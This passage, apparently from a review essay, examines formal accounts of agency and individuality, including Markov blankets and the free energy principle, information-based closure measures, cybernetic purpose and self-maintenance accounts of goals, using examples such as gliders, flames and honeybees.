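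The first response seems the most promising. The gliders' two futures differ because of a difference inside the entities, which the noisy example lacks. Biehl mentions a similar requirement, that an outside observer who sees everything should be able to predict the action from events hidden from internal observers. Adding this requirement would strengthen the definition of action without making entities redundant, because we would still need to know where an entity ends before looking inside it.

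In *When is an action caused from within*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of internal connection directly. They evolved simulated agents that move left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each agent's "brain" had up to eight binary nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. For each motor state, they identified the earlier node states that caused it and measured the strength of the connection in bits. They then calculated how much of that strength came from hidden nodes and how much from sensors.

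They compared agents evolved with two sensors to successful agents evolved to do the same task with only one. Hidden nodes made up a larger share of the direct causes in the one-sensor agents, which need to combine information from several time steps. Using two sensors on a harder task didn't increase this share. So the measure can distinguish between ways of producing behaviour that the test for entity action would treat alike.

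A motor that followed a fresh coin toss would have no earlier causes, so this measure would exclude pure noise. It wouldn't exclude the constant bit, because the bit's previous value is the only cause of its present value. Juel and colleagues also start with an agent whose sensors and motors they have specified, so applying their measure to patterns would still require an entity-set.

Rovelli is more willing to let noise count as agency. He distinguishes random agents from independent agents, whose internal dynamics are too complex for us to reconstruct. In his very simple model of a choice, a hot body occasionally passes heat to one of $N$ parts of a colder system. On the large scale, we can't predict which part will receive the heat, so the event produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and Rovelli regards this as an example of agency. He argues that the physics is the same whether the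 unpredictability comes from a complex computation, quantum randomness or small thermal fluctuations. This is a reasonable account of how new information can appear in a lawful world, but it doesn't help to distinguish an animal's decision from a random transfer of heat.

### Goals left undefined

Biehl and Polani treat goal-directedness as a separate requirement and don't define it for entities. In their account, an entity can act without any purpose, whereas many philosophical accounts make purpose part of what an action is. The entity is an agent only if its actions are also directed towards a goal. Biehl expects a definition of goals to connect perceptions with actions, since goal-directed behaviour has to adapt to what the entity perceives. This would exclude the constant bit, which perceives nothing.

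It might not exclude noise. Biehl and Polani suggest that independent random events aren't useful for achieving a goal, but they acknowledge that random number generators may be a counterexample. For instance, an animal that flees in random directions is harder to catch.

In their 2015 paper, Biehl and Polani measure apparent goal-directedness by how much a standard program such as gzip can compress the sequence of observations. They assume that any directedness will show up as a pattern. A thief who tries one safe combination after another scores above zero because the thief never repeats a combination, while a particle jostled at random by molecules scores very low. But a thrown ball scores high because its path follows a simple equation, and observations of a stone that never moves would compress even better.

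## Markov blankets and other statistical boundaries

Biehl and Polani's definitions of action and perception apply to whatever entities somebody supplies, and integrated patterns are very costly to calculate. Other researchers look for an agent's boundary in the statistical relations between variables. The best-known proposal uses the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. If $i$ is the inside, $e$ the outside and $b$ the blanket, then

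$$p(i,e\mid b)=p(i\mid b)\,p(e\mid b).$$

Judea Pearl introduced the idea in the 1980s to simplify calculations in networks of probabilities. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate it with the knee-jerk reflex. The spinal neurons that move the leg respond both to a doctor's hammer and to commands from the patient's brain:

```
doctor's intention  --> hammer --------+

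+--> spinal neurons --+
patient's intention --> brain command -+                     +--> leg moves

somebody's kick -----+
```

An arrow means that one variable directly influences another. In a network without loops, a variable's blanket consists of the variables that directly influence it, the variables it directly influences, and those variables' other direct influences. The blanket of the brain's command is therefore the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer. The hammer is included because it affects what we can infer from the neurons' firing. If they fired and no hammer struck, the brain very probably sent a command. Once we know the states of all three, we can learn nothing more about the command from the rest of the network.

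The spinal neurons have a different blanket, made up of the hammer, the command, the leg's movement and the kick. Every variable has a blanket, so somebody must decide what is inside before a blanket can show where the boundary is.

### Friston's soup

The neuroscientist Karl Friston (2013) argued in *Life as we know it* that Markov blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces are short-range, because distant things can then affect each other only through what lies between them. He concluded that lifelike behaviour is almost inevitable too, and simulated a "primordial soup" to support this.

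The soup contained 128 subsystems, each with a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that fluctuated chaotically. Subsystems within a distance of one affected each other's electrochemistry. They repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly if their electrochemical states agreed. Friction and a pull towards the centre kept them together. Friston chose a third of them at random and stopped them from affecting the others' electrochemistry.

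After 2,048 simulated seconds, he recorded which subsystems had influenced which others during the last 256. He put the result in a matrix $A$ and calculated

$$B=A+A^{\mathsf T}+A^{\mathsf T}A,$$

whose three terms cover the three kinds of blanket member. The main eigenvector of $B$ scores each subsystem on how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. Friston took the eight highest-scoring subsystems as the internal ones, and $B$ then gave their blanket. He called a blanket member "sensory" if external subsystems influenced it and "active" if they didn't.

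The eight internal subsystems formed a small loop, with the blanket wrapped around them and 82 external subsystems beyond it. Friston compared the result to a cell with a membrane and a supporting skeleton. The subsystems that couldn't influence others drifted to the edge, and none of them was internal in any simulation. The method makes them unlikely to be classed as internal, because a subsystem without influence has fewer entries in $B$ and so tends to score lower. Bruineberg and colleagues observe that it is also unsurprising for the blanket to surround the internal subsystems in a crowded soup with short-range forces.

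Friston then tested whether internal activity carried information about events outside by using it to predict the movement of each external subsystem. He repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five subsystems were more predictable than any in the reversed version, and the most predictable was the one furthest from the cluster. This is good evidence of a statistical link across the blanket, but weaker evidence of anticipation, because the predictors included internal activity from up to 16 seconds after each movement as well as before it.

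In the last experiment, Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemistry. The cluster broke up within 512 seconds in each case, whereas an untouched cluster kept its arrangement. He took this as a simple form of autopoiesis. But subsystems attract each other only when their electrochemical states agree, so disrupting that agreement should loosen any cluster, whether or not it maintained itself.

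The simulation determines the blanket once we have the eight internal subsystems, but Friston chose the number eight. He acknowledges that a system can have many blankets, such as those of an animal, its organs and their cells. He conjectures that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy, but adds that low entropy isn't enough, because a petrified stone has it too.

### Are "sensory" and "active" just names?

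Friston's general equations, leaving out the noise, are

$$\dot e=f_e(e,s,a),\quad \dot s=f_s(e,s,a),\quad \dot a=f_a(s,a,i),\quad \dot i=f_i(s,a,i),$$

where $s$ is sensory, $a$ is active and a dot means the rate of change. External variables don't directly affect active or internal ones, and internal variables don't directly affect sensory or external ones. Given the inside, anyone who knows the direction of each influence can sort the blanket in the same way, so in this limited sense the dynamics supply the distinction.

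Markov blankets don't determine which side is the agent. The equations keep the same form if we swap the internal and external variables and also swap the sensory and active ones. After the swap, the surroundings are the agent, sensing the organism's actions and acting on its senses, much as a room can be the agent that perceives its heater.

The definitions also vary. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, some publications call the influences on internal variables sensory and the effects of internal variables active, and overlook the remaining blanket members. Applied to the blanket of the brain's command, this disagrees with Friston's 2013 rule:

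| Member of the blanket | Sensory if an external variable influences it | Sensory if it influences the inside, active if the inside influences it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's intention | Active | Sensory |
| Hammer | Sensory | Neither |
| Spinal neurons | Active | Active |

Friston's rule classifies the hammer as sensory, although the hammer has no effect on the brain's command, and the patient's intention as active, although the command has no effect on the intention. Such cases may be harder to notice in the soup, where influences run in loops, but the definition is supposed to be general.

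Friston's paper describes sensory states as "the agent's sensations", which is more than the arrows establish. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the spinal neurons infer the doctor's intention from the hammer, and think they would be a very unusual kind of agent if so. They report that Friston and his collaborators have since moved towards a less literal reading, on which "sensory" just means "influenced from outside". This avoids the absurdity, but then calling a variable sensory doesn't imply that it has anything to do with perception.

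### The free energy argument

The free energy principle goes further and treats whatever lies behind a blanket as if it had beliefs. Friston assumes that the system is ergodic, so that the share of time it spends in each state settles down to a fixed distribution $p$. He then lets the internal state $i$ stand for a probability distribution $q(e\mid i)$, which he interprets as a belief about the outside. Free energy is

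$$F(s,a,i)=-\ln p(s,a,i)+D\big[q(e\mid i)\,\|\,p(e\mid s,a,i)\big].$$

The first term is large when the organism and its blanket are in a rare state. $D$ measures how far the belief departs from the correct distribution over external states, and is zero only if the two are equal. According to Friston's "free energy lemma", we can always describe internal and active variables as moving downhill on some such $F$. If so, the system will appear to keep itself in its usual states while forming accurate beliefs about its surroundings.

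Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found several gaps in this argument. First, Friston's 2013 paper defines the blanket by the influences between variables, while later papers define it by statistical independence in the long-run distribution. Biehl and his co-authors proved that neither condition implies the other.

Two toy systems show why. Suppose $b$ is a fresh coin toss at every step, and $i$ and $e$ each copy its previous value. All influence runs through $b$. But $i$ and $e$ always agree, and the present toss is independent of the previous one, so knowing the present value of $b$ doesn't make them independent. The earlier XOR example, with $M'=M\oplus E$ and $E'=M$, shows the reverse. The two bits influence each other directly, yet at any moment they are independent without any blanket.

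Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the lemma itself, in which no belief that depends only on $i$ has the required property. If the belief may also depend on $s$ and $a$, the lemma is trivially true, because we can define $q$ as the correct distribution. The argument therefore needs a condition between these two. They further showed that the assumptions of one later paper force the variables into a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal and back. Sensory variables then have no direct effect on internal ones, so it is doubtful that they should be called sensory. The critique leaves open whether these problems can be fixed, and it doesn't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

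Defenders have mostly responded by revising the theory. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) disputed how a later critique by Aguilera and colleagues treated free energy, but credited the critique with improving their understanding of the free energy principle's scope. The main revision applies the blanket condition to whole histories instead of single moments. This handles the coin example, because a full record of $b$ determines both $i$ and $e$.

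Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead use this version in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), but their equations allow a boundary variable to respond to both sides. The two sides can then fail to be independent given the boundary. For example, if $b$ becomes the XOR of $i$ and $e$, knowing $b$ and $i$ determines $e$. Friston's four-way division avoids this problem because no blanket variable responds directly to both sides.

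### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues make a more general objection. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world, and accuse the free energy literature of moving from the first to the second without argument. A physical membrane may explain why two sets of variables are independent, but the independence is a fact about the chosen variables.

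In the soup, for example, Friston built his matrix from electrochemical influence and left out the Newtonian forces that the subsystems also exert on each other. Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for this omission. Adding detail to a model can also change which variables belong to the blanket. A doctor's hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add these steps to the network, the hammer no longer influences the spinal neurons directly, so it no longer belongs to the blanket of the brain's command. Researchers normally choose the simplest model that fits their data, so the level of detail depends on the data, and brain scans, for instance, don't resolve single neurons.

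Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that defenders can either keep the blanket as a harmless mathematical tool or add metaphysical premises, in which case their metaphysical conclusions depend on those premises. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between the two readings. This seems right, since a blanket that coincides with a membrane in many independent models has a better claim to be real than one that appears in a single model. But then the support for the boundary comes from the agreement between models. Other commentators go further than the original critique. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", and *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) denies that even Friston blankets can do what their proponents want.

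### Boundaries that move

In 2013, Friston argued that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas constantly flows through its surface and destroys any pattern of interactions. A blanket tied to particular molecules also fails for organisms, as does a fixed list of particles.

Beck and Ramstead allow the blanket to move, which makes the surplus of blankets far worse. In a row of cells where each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours, every cell at every moment has a blanket of ten others, whatever happens in the row. They therefore add the principle that the best division is the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

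Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each microscopic element "internal", "boundary" or "environment". An element's label can change over time, but not directly between internal and environment. A few large-scale variables summarise the elements with each label, and the internal and environmental variables can interact only through the boundary variables. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the large-scale model. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run that did best on a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

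They first applied it to Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock against each other. A method with fixed blankets always picked out an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. In its second most common solution, it labelled the stationary balls as the boundary, and a moving ball as the object on one side and the environment on the other.

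The next test used 200 simulations of a flame travelling along a fuse. The best solutions labelled the burning region as the object and followed it until it went out. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt part as the object instead. The algorithm infers the labels for each history separately, so it allows for counterfactual variation, meaning that the same piece of fuse can belong to a flame in one history and not in another.

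Beck and Ramstead consider the debate about moving blankets resolved. They have shown that a blanket model can follow a flame, but in their other results the label "object" implies little. For a single point moving chaotically between two regions (the Lorenz attractor), the algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other. In a simulation of particles that assemble into something like a cell, they allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm found five, including a "simple" and a "complex" membrane. These were the same membrane at two stages, so the labels corresponded more closely to kinds of behaviour than to individual objects.

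They acknowledge the observer's role. In their view, good labels are useful for prediction and compression and don't need to have metaphysical significance. The investigator also supplies the measurements, the maximum number of objects and the form of the model. The current version of their method treats the large-scale dynamics as linear, and they say it can't reliably predict a system's future.

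### Carrying information forward

Krakauer and colleagues start from persistence. For them, an individual is a collection of variables that carries information from its own past into its future. With $M$ as the candidate and $E$ as everything else, they divide the total information about the candidate's next state in two ways:

$$I(M';M,E)=I(M';M)+I(M';E\mid M)=I(M';E)+I(M';M\mid E).$$

The first division credits the candidate with everything its own state predicts. What remains, $I(M';E\mid M)$, is new information from outside, which Krakauer and colleagues call non-closure. The other division credits the environment first and leaves $I(M';M\mid E)$, the one-step form of the autonomy measure. Subtracting this from $I(M';M)$ gives "non-trivial closure", which is high when a candidate predicts itself well and its environment also carries that information. Four one-bit candidates show how the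 measures differ:

| Candidate | $I(M';M)$ | Non-closure | $I(M';M\mid E)$ | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its value; $E$ is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps its value; $E$ always matches it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a fresh coin toss in $E$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Becomes the XOR of itself and a fresh toss in $E$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In their 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues expect single organisms to score high on $I(M';M\mid E)$ and colonies to score high on non-trivial closure. The 2020 version distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven individuals, which depend on their environments to different degrees. In both versions, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

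*A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are $2^n-2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into a candidate and its environment. A 4-by-4 grid already has 65,534, so a complete search soon becomes impossible as $n$ grows. Researchers can avoid the search by measuring candidates they already recognise. *Community First Theory* does this by applying closure measures to dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their sisters. Once there were eight cells, 27 per cent had futures that were effectively self-determined, and some of the coupling returned before the next division. These results show how individual the cells were, but they don't test whether the measures could have identified the cells without prior knowledge of them.

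### One boundary for every history

These measures are averages over all histories, so they don't allow for counterfactual variation. In the Game of Life, for example, if the grid's edges join up and all initial states are equally likely, moving a set of cells doesn't change any of its scores. So if one 3-by-3 block is an individual, every 3-by-3 block is, whether it contains a glider or is empty.

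One could average over a narrower range of histories, such as those that begin with a glider in a certain place, but then somebody has to find the glider first. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, instead defines individuals within a single history of a cellular automaton. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x\mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ from $y$. If a region has content $v$ and a region at the next step has content $v'$, the cost of going from one to the other is

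$$\max\{K(v'\mid v),\,K(v\mid v')\},$$

with the rule and the two times also given. A step is cheap if each content nearly determines the other. A chain of cheap steps can follow something that moves, and its content may change completely in the long run.

Linking regions by short programs is not enough to locate a simple object. A short program can reproduce the whole history of a lone glider, so chains of such links also run through the empty space around it. Doubrovinski therefore adds interventions. We replace the content of the earlier region, leave everything else alone and run the rule again. The later region counts as a descendant only if a short program can locate it and if, for at least three-quarters of the possible replacements, its content identifies the replacement to within a few bits.

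Interventions also distinguish exact copies. Information about content can't distinguish two identical gliders, but disturbing one need not affect the other. Under the parity rule, a cell's next value depends on whether an odd number of its neighbours are ON. Doubrovinski proves that under this rule a square region of side $q$ splits into four separate individuals by step $q$, and nobody has to specify their locations in advance.

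The definitions still take as given the cells and the possible ways of replacing their contents. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable in general, and changing the programming language can change its value by up to a constant. This constant matters little for large objects, but Beer's glider has only 22 cells, and the constant could easily exceed 22 bits.

### A system's own perspective

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, uses "intrinsic" in another sense. It aims to describe what a system is from its own perspective, independent of what an observer could learn by watching it. The theory measures how far a system's present state constrains its own past and future, and how much of that constraint is lost when the system is cut at its weakest point. Among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest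 score counts. An animal and its cells therefore can't both qualify, whereas Friston's account and that of Krakauer and colleagues both allow individuals to contain other individuals.

Because the score depends on the present state, the boundary can change from moment to moment. The calculation still begins with a list of units and the probabilities of what they do when somebody sets their states. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) proposes a link between this theory and the free energy principle, but the two treat the inside of a system differently. Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever is inside. In integrated information theory, a network whose signals run only forwards scores zero, even if it behaves identically to a highly integrated one. A system can also score highly without acting on anything, so a high score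 could identify a whole that isn't an agent.

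## Goals derived from self-maintenance

A system can have a boundary, defined by high integration or by a Markov blanket, without having a goal. The main attempt to derive goals from a system's dynamics starts with systems that must keep working to exist. On this account, their goal is whatever keeps them in existence. A competing proposal, which is older and simpler, is that a goal is whatever a feedback mechanism steers towards.

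### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) to this work. In that short and influential essay, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set out to make purpose a respectable scientific concept.

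"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and calls it active if the object supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A target-seeking torpedo is therefore purposeful, but a clock isn't, because its orderly movement has no final condition.

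The words "may be interpreted" seem to leave everything to the observer. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the definition is vague, but insist that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who lifts a glass of water selects the goal and not the individual muscle contractions. For machines, they rely on negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. The simplest case is

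$$x_{t+1}=x_t+k(g-x_t),$$

where $x$ is the object's position, $g$ is the goal and $k$ is the strength of the correction. Each step multiplies the error by $1-k$, so the object approaches the goal if $k$ is between 0 and 2. If $k$ is above 2, it overshoots by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such overshooting to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their lips.

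The present error causes each correction, so this account does not require the future to influence the past. But the definition excludes very little. If a cup of coffee cools according to $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+2$, we can rewrite the equation as $x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1(20-x_t)$. Under this definition, the coffee then has a goal of 20 degrees and corrects its error at each step. The same rewriting works for any linear system that converges to a fixed value.

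The philosopher Richard Taylor raised objections of this kind in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). The same issue of *Philosophy of Science* contained a reply and his rejoinder. Taylor observed that on the 1943 definition even a motionless object exhibits behaviour if the things around it move. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. His best-known example is a compass needle, which returns to north whenever something disturbs it.

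In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the needle's behaviour as passive but thought it desirable to regard it as purposeful, with the needle's resting position as the goal. This was a large concession, because the 1943 essay had treated purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour.

Ernst von Glasersfeld offers a better answer in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*. An external magnetic field determines where a compass needle comes to rest, whereas a feedback device compares what it senses with an internal reference value. Two thermostats at the same temperature can therefore behave differently because their settings differ. This distinguishes a thermostat from cooling coffee, but the needle is a harder case than he allows. Reversing its magnetisation makes it turn the other way in the same field, so the needle also has an internal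 property that determines where it settles.

Even when a reference value is clearly internal to a system, someone outside the system may have set it. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because the steering mechanism is part of it, but the navy chose the target.

### Norms from precariousness

Enactivism is an approach to the mind that Francisco Varela and others founded in 1991. Enactivists look for goals that a system has without anyone installing them. They start with autopoietic systems, which produce themselves, and add that these systems are precarious, meaning that they depend on parts that wear out and that their own activity must replace. A cell, unlike a stone, falls apart if it stops working. Some of the things a cell can do therefore preserve it and others destroy it, regardless of any observer. Enactivists regard self-maintenance as the most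 basic norm because the cell itself can fail to meet it.

One can object that the dynamics include trajectories on which the system lasts and trajectories on which it doesn't, but nothing that marks the second kind as failures. The usual answer is that whether a precarious system lasts depends on its own activity, and that once it ends, nothing can go well or badly for it. I think this is a good reason to single out survival among the states a system might tend towards. It doesn't quite show that survival is good for the system, which is what the word "norm" suggests.

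*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) gives a current version of the account. It starts with constraints, which are relatively lasting structures that channel faster processes. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being consumed by it. Over a longer period the enzyme decays, and the cell has to make another. A system is autonomous if the processes that its constraints channel also regenerate those constraints. A thermostat isn't autonomous, because people chose what it senses and must repair it when it breaks. Viruses also aren't autonomous on their own, since they depend on a host's machinery.

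López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish autonomy from three further conditions:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints it depends on | Order that outside conditions sustain |
| Goal-directedness | Favours courses that keep it viable | Settling into equilibrium, or pursuing a goal that somebody else assigned |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in light of possible futures | Fixed feedback on variables that somebody else chose |
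| Open-endedness | Changes the variables, constraints and norms that define its future options | Adjusting parameters within a fixed set of options |

On this view, self-maintenance can give a system a goal without making it an agent. A system might recover from every disturbance and still only react to what has already happened. Agency also requires anticipation, in which a structure that the system has built up over its history affects what it does before the relevant event happens.

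Their proposed test compares two predictions of the system's action, $A$:

$$\text{index}=\mathcal L(A\mid R)-\mathcal L(A\mid R,I).$$

$\mathcal L$ measures the error in predicting the action from the listed variables. $R$ covers the system's sensors, surroundings, history and viability, and $I$ stands for internal variables that may represent the future. The index is positive if knowing $I$ improves the prediction.

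By itself, this test would count a coin toss inside the system as anticipation. If the toss decides whether an animal turns left or right, knowing the toss greatly improves our prediction, but the toss doesn't anticipate anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore add an experiment in which investigators disrupt $I$ and check whether the system copes less well with new conditions, while controlling for general damage. Most random processes would fail this second test, but the random turns of a fleeing animal could pass both without anticipating anything, since making the turns predictable would make the animal easier to catch. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that no single measurement is sufficient and present their indices as a first step towards experiments.

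It is also unclear where anticipation begins. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that self-producing organisation, once it unfolds in time, already yields a primitive form of anticipation. Every physical system unfolds in time, so every autonomous system should have some anticipation. In their scheme, agents seem to differ from other autonomous systems by sensing and responding in ways that they maintain and can revise.

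### Scrambling what a system knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a way to calculate how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it survive. They break the correlations between the system and its surroundings and measure how much this harms its survival. For example, a bird that hides food remembers the hiding places. If we moved such birds to random forests, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would die within a year.

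Let $X$ be the system, $Y$ its environment and $\tau$ the period of interest. We run the dynamics from the actual initial distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$, and again from the scrambled one, $p(x_0)p(y_0)$, in which the two are independent. The value of the information is the difference in viability at the end:

$$\Delta V=V(p_{X_\tau})-V(\hat p_{X_\tau}).$$

The hat marks the scrambled run. The viability function $V$ measures the extent to which the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy for $V$ because an organism can maintain itself in only a tiny fraction of its possible states, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in one of them, whichever they are.

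Some correlations between a system and its environment don't affect the system's viability. To find the ones that do, we scramble as many of the correlations as we can without changing viability. The mutual information that remains is the amount of semantic information, and the information removed by scrambling is meaningless to the system.

In their example, an agent moves along a row of five locations. It starts at location 3, and food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent has a "target", which initially matches the food's location exactly and so carries $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits, of information about it. The agent moves towards this target, eats if it comes within one location of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating.

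If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat immediately, so it doesn't matter which of the three its target is. We can scramble the distinction between them but must keep locations 1 and 5 separate. The remaining information is

$$2\times 0.2\,\log_2 5+0.6\,\log_2\tfrac{5}{3}\approx 1.37\ \text{bits}.$$

About 59 per cent of the original information is therefore semantic.

If we scramble everything, the agent still eats whenever the food is at 2, 3 or 4. When the food is at 1, the agent eats only if its target is 1 or 2, which happens two-fifths of the time, and the same applies at the other end. It therefore misses the food with probability $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. Death has very high entropy in this model, so the loss of viability is large, about 22.1 bits after five steps. If the agent instead moves away from food, it does worse with accurate information than without it, so its information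 has negative value.

This definition doesn't require the system to have identifiable sensors or an internal model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information.

### Does a flame have a goal?

Flames and hurricanes persist for a while by drawing energy from their surroundings, so an account based on self-maintenance has to explain whether they have goals too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider hurricanes over the Caribbean in summer. If we swapped their surroundings for others with warm oceans and cool air, the hurricanes would be about as strong an hour later. Information therefore has little value for a hurricane, as for a rock.

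However, this result depends on which surroundings we include. In one example, flames may burn at a set of sites. A flame lasts another step if its site has fuel and otherwise goes out, and an unlit site never lights. If half the sites have both a flame and fuel and the other half have neither, the flames and the fuel share 1 bit of mutual information.

After one step, half the sites are still alight. If we instead distribute the flames and fuel independently, only a quarter of the sites have both, so only a quarter are alight after one step. If viability is the probability of being alight, removing the correlation between flame and fuel lowers viability by 0.25, and the whole bit of information is semantic. But if we include only sites with fuel, there is no correlation to remove, and the flame has no semantic information.

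The hurricanes are like the second case. If we included cold oceans and waited several days, scrambling would move some hurricanes over cold water, where they would weaken.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the initial distribution, the timescale and the division into system and environment are "subjective" choices. They suggest making them more objectively, by selecting whichever maximise a measure such as the value of information. For the flame, this value is

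$$p(\text{flame and fuel})-p(\text{flame})\,p(\text{fuel}),$$

which has a maximum of 0.25. It reaches this maximum in exactly the population where half the sites have both and half have neither. The more objective procedure therefore selects the case in which the flame has semantic information.

They can reply that one bit isn't much, since they treat agency as a matter of degree. They also propose that high semantic information is necessary for life, but perhaps not sufficient. This is a fair defence, but it means the measure ranks flames below birds without showing that flames have no goals.

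López-Díaz and Gershenson instead exclude flames because a flame doesn't produce or repair the constraints that sustain it. This seems mostly right, since a candle flame doesn't make its wick. But it does melt the wax, vaporise it and draw in fresh air, so it renews some of the conditions for its own burning. Whether these conditions count as constraints depends on the timescale, because in López-Díaz and Gershenson's framework a structure is a constraint only relative to a faster process. They recommend reporting how strong the evidence is for each constraint instead of a simple yes or no, and for a candle flame the evidence would presumably be mixed.

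### Who decides what counts as survival

The flame example used the probability of being alight, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert would allow as an alternative viability function. Their preferred function, which treats lower entropy as higher viability, can give the opposite answer. If "alight" and "unlit" are the only two states, the entropy is 1 bit without scrambling and about 0.81 bits with it, because most of the scrambled sites are unlit. Scrambling then appears to improve viability. They deal with this by also counting the microscopic arrangements within each state. Scrambling appears to reduce viability again once "unlit" has about 0.76 bits more of this internal entropy than "alight". Whether scrambling appears to help or harm the flame therefore depends on how much internal entropy we assign to each state.

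Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a system remains the same thing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. One could instead specify which states count as survival, but they consider this extremely difficult even for a bacterium. Beer met a similar problem with gliders, where several rules for deciding whether a glider has survived a collision are equally compatible with the dynamics.

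A system's semantic information also depends on the timescale chosen. A bird's memory of its food stores is of little use over the next minute, and it makes no difference over a thousand years because the bird will be dead either way. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales from about 100 milliseconds to 100 years. A warning to jump out of the way matters at the short end of this range, and a fact about diet matters at the long end.

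They concede that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that this is less arbitrary than choosing a goal, because a viability function applies to every physical system and nearly every goal requires the agent to continue existing for a while. They also hope it may be possible to derive the function from the states in which the combined system and environment tend to settle. Nearly every goal does require survival, but this shows only that survival is useful for most goals, not that those goals come from it. For example, a courier has to stay alive to deliver a letter, but the need to stay alive doesn't determine the address.

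López-Díaz and Gershenson also require investigators to declare a boundary, a scale, a period and the variables that measure viability. As a safeguard, investigators repeat the analysis with other plausible choices and check whether the result holds. Scientists usually deal with such problems this way, and for a bacterium most sensible choices may well give the same result. That would be good evidence that the norm belongs to the bacterium and not to the description. But someone still has to judge which choices are plausible, and the disputed cases are likely to be those where different choices give different results.

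### Agents that sacrifice themselves

Biehl's working definition of an agent allows goals that don't benefit it. An account based on self-maintenance has more difficulty with these.

A honeybee that stings a bear dies as a result. If we scramble the bee's information about intruders, it will sometimes prepare to attack when nothing is there, and survive. Accurate information therefore lowers the bee's viability and has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call such behaviour "pathological" and count it as an advantage of their framework that information can mislead a system this way. But there really was a bear, so the bee wasn't misled.

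A defender can treat the colony as the system instead. The bee's information then helps to preserve the colony, so its value is positive. This explains stinging well, but it makes defence the colony's goal rather than the bee's. It also doesn't account for a person who drowns while trying to save a stranger, because the two don't form a self-maintaining system.

The enactive account has a more promising reply. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow open-ended agents to revise their norms, provided their organisation survives the revision. A person could come to value strangers' lives, live for decades more and then die for that value. Self-maintenance would explain how a being with norms came to exist, but it would not determine what those norms later become. I find this more plausible than the claim that every goal is really survival. However, it means we can no longer infer an agent's goals from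 the conditions for its continued existence, which was the method's main attraction.

### Where an act starts

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) focuses on how a system could start an act and change its own goals. It distinguishes four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. Its model describes the agent at two levels.

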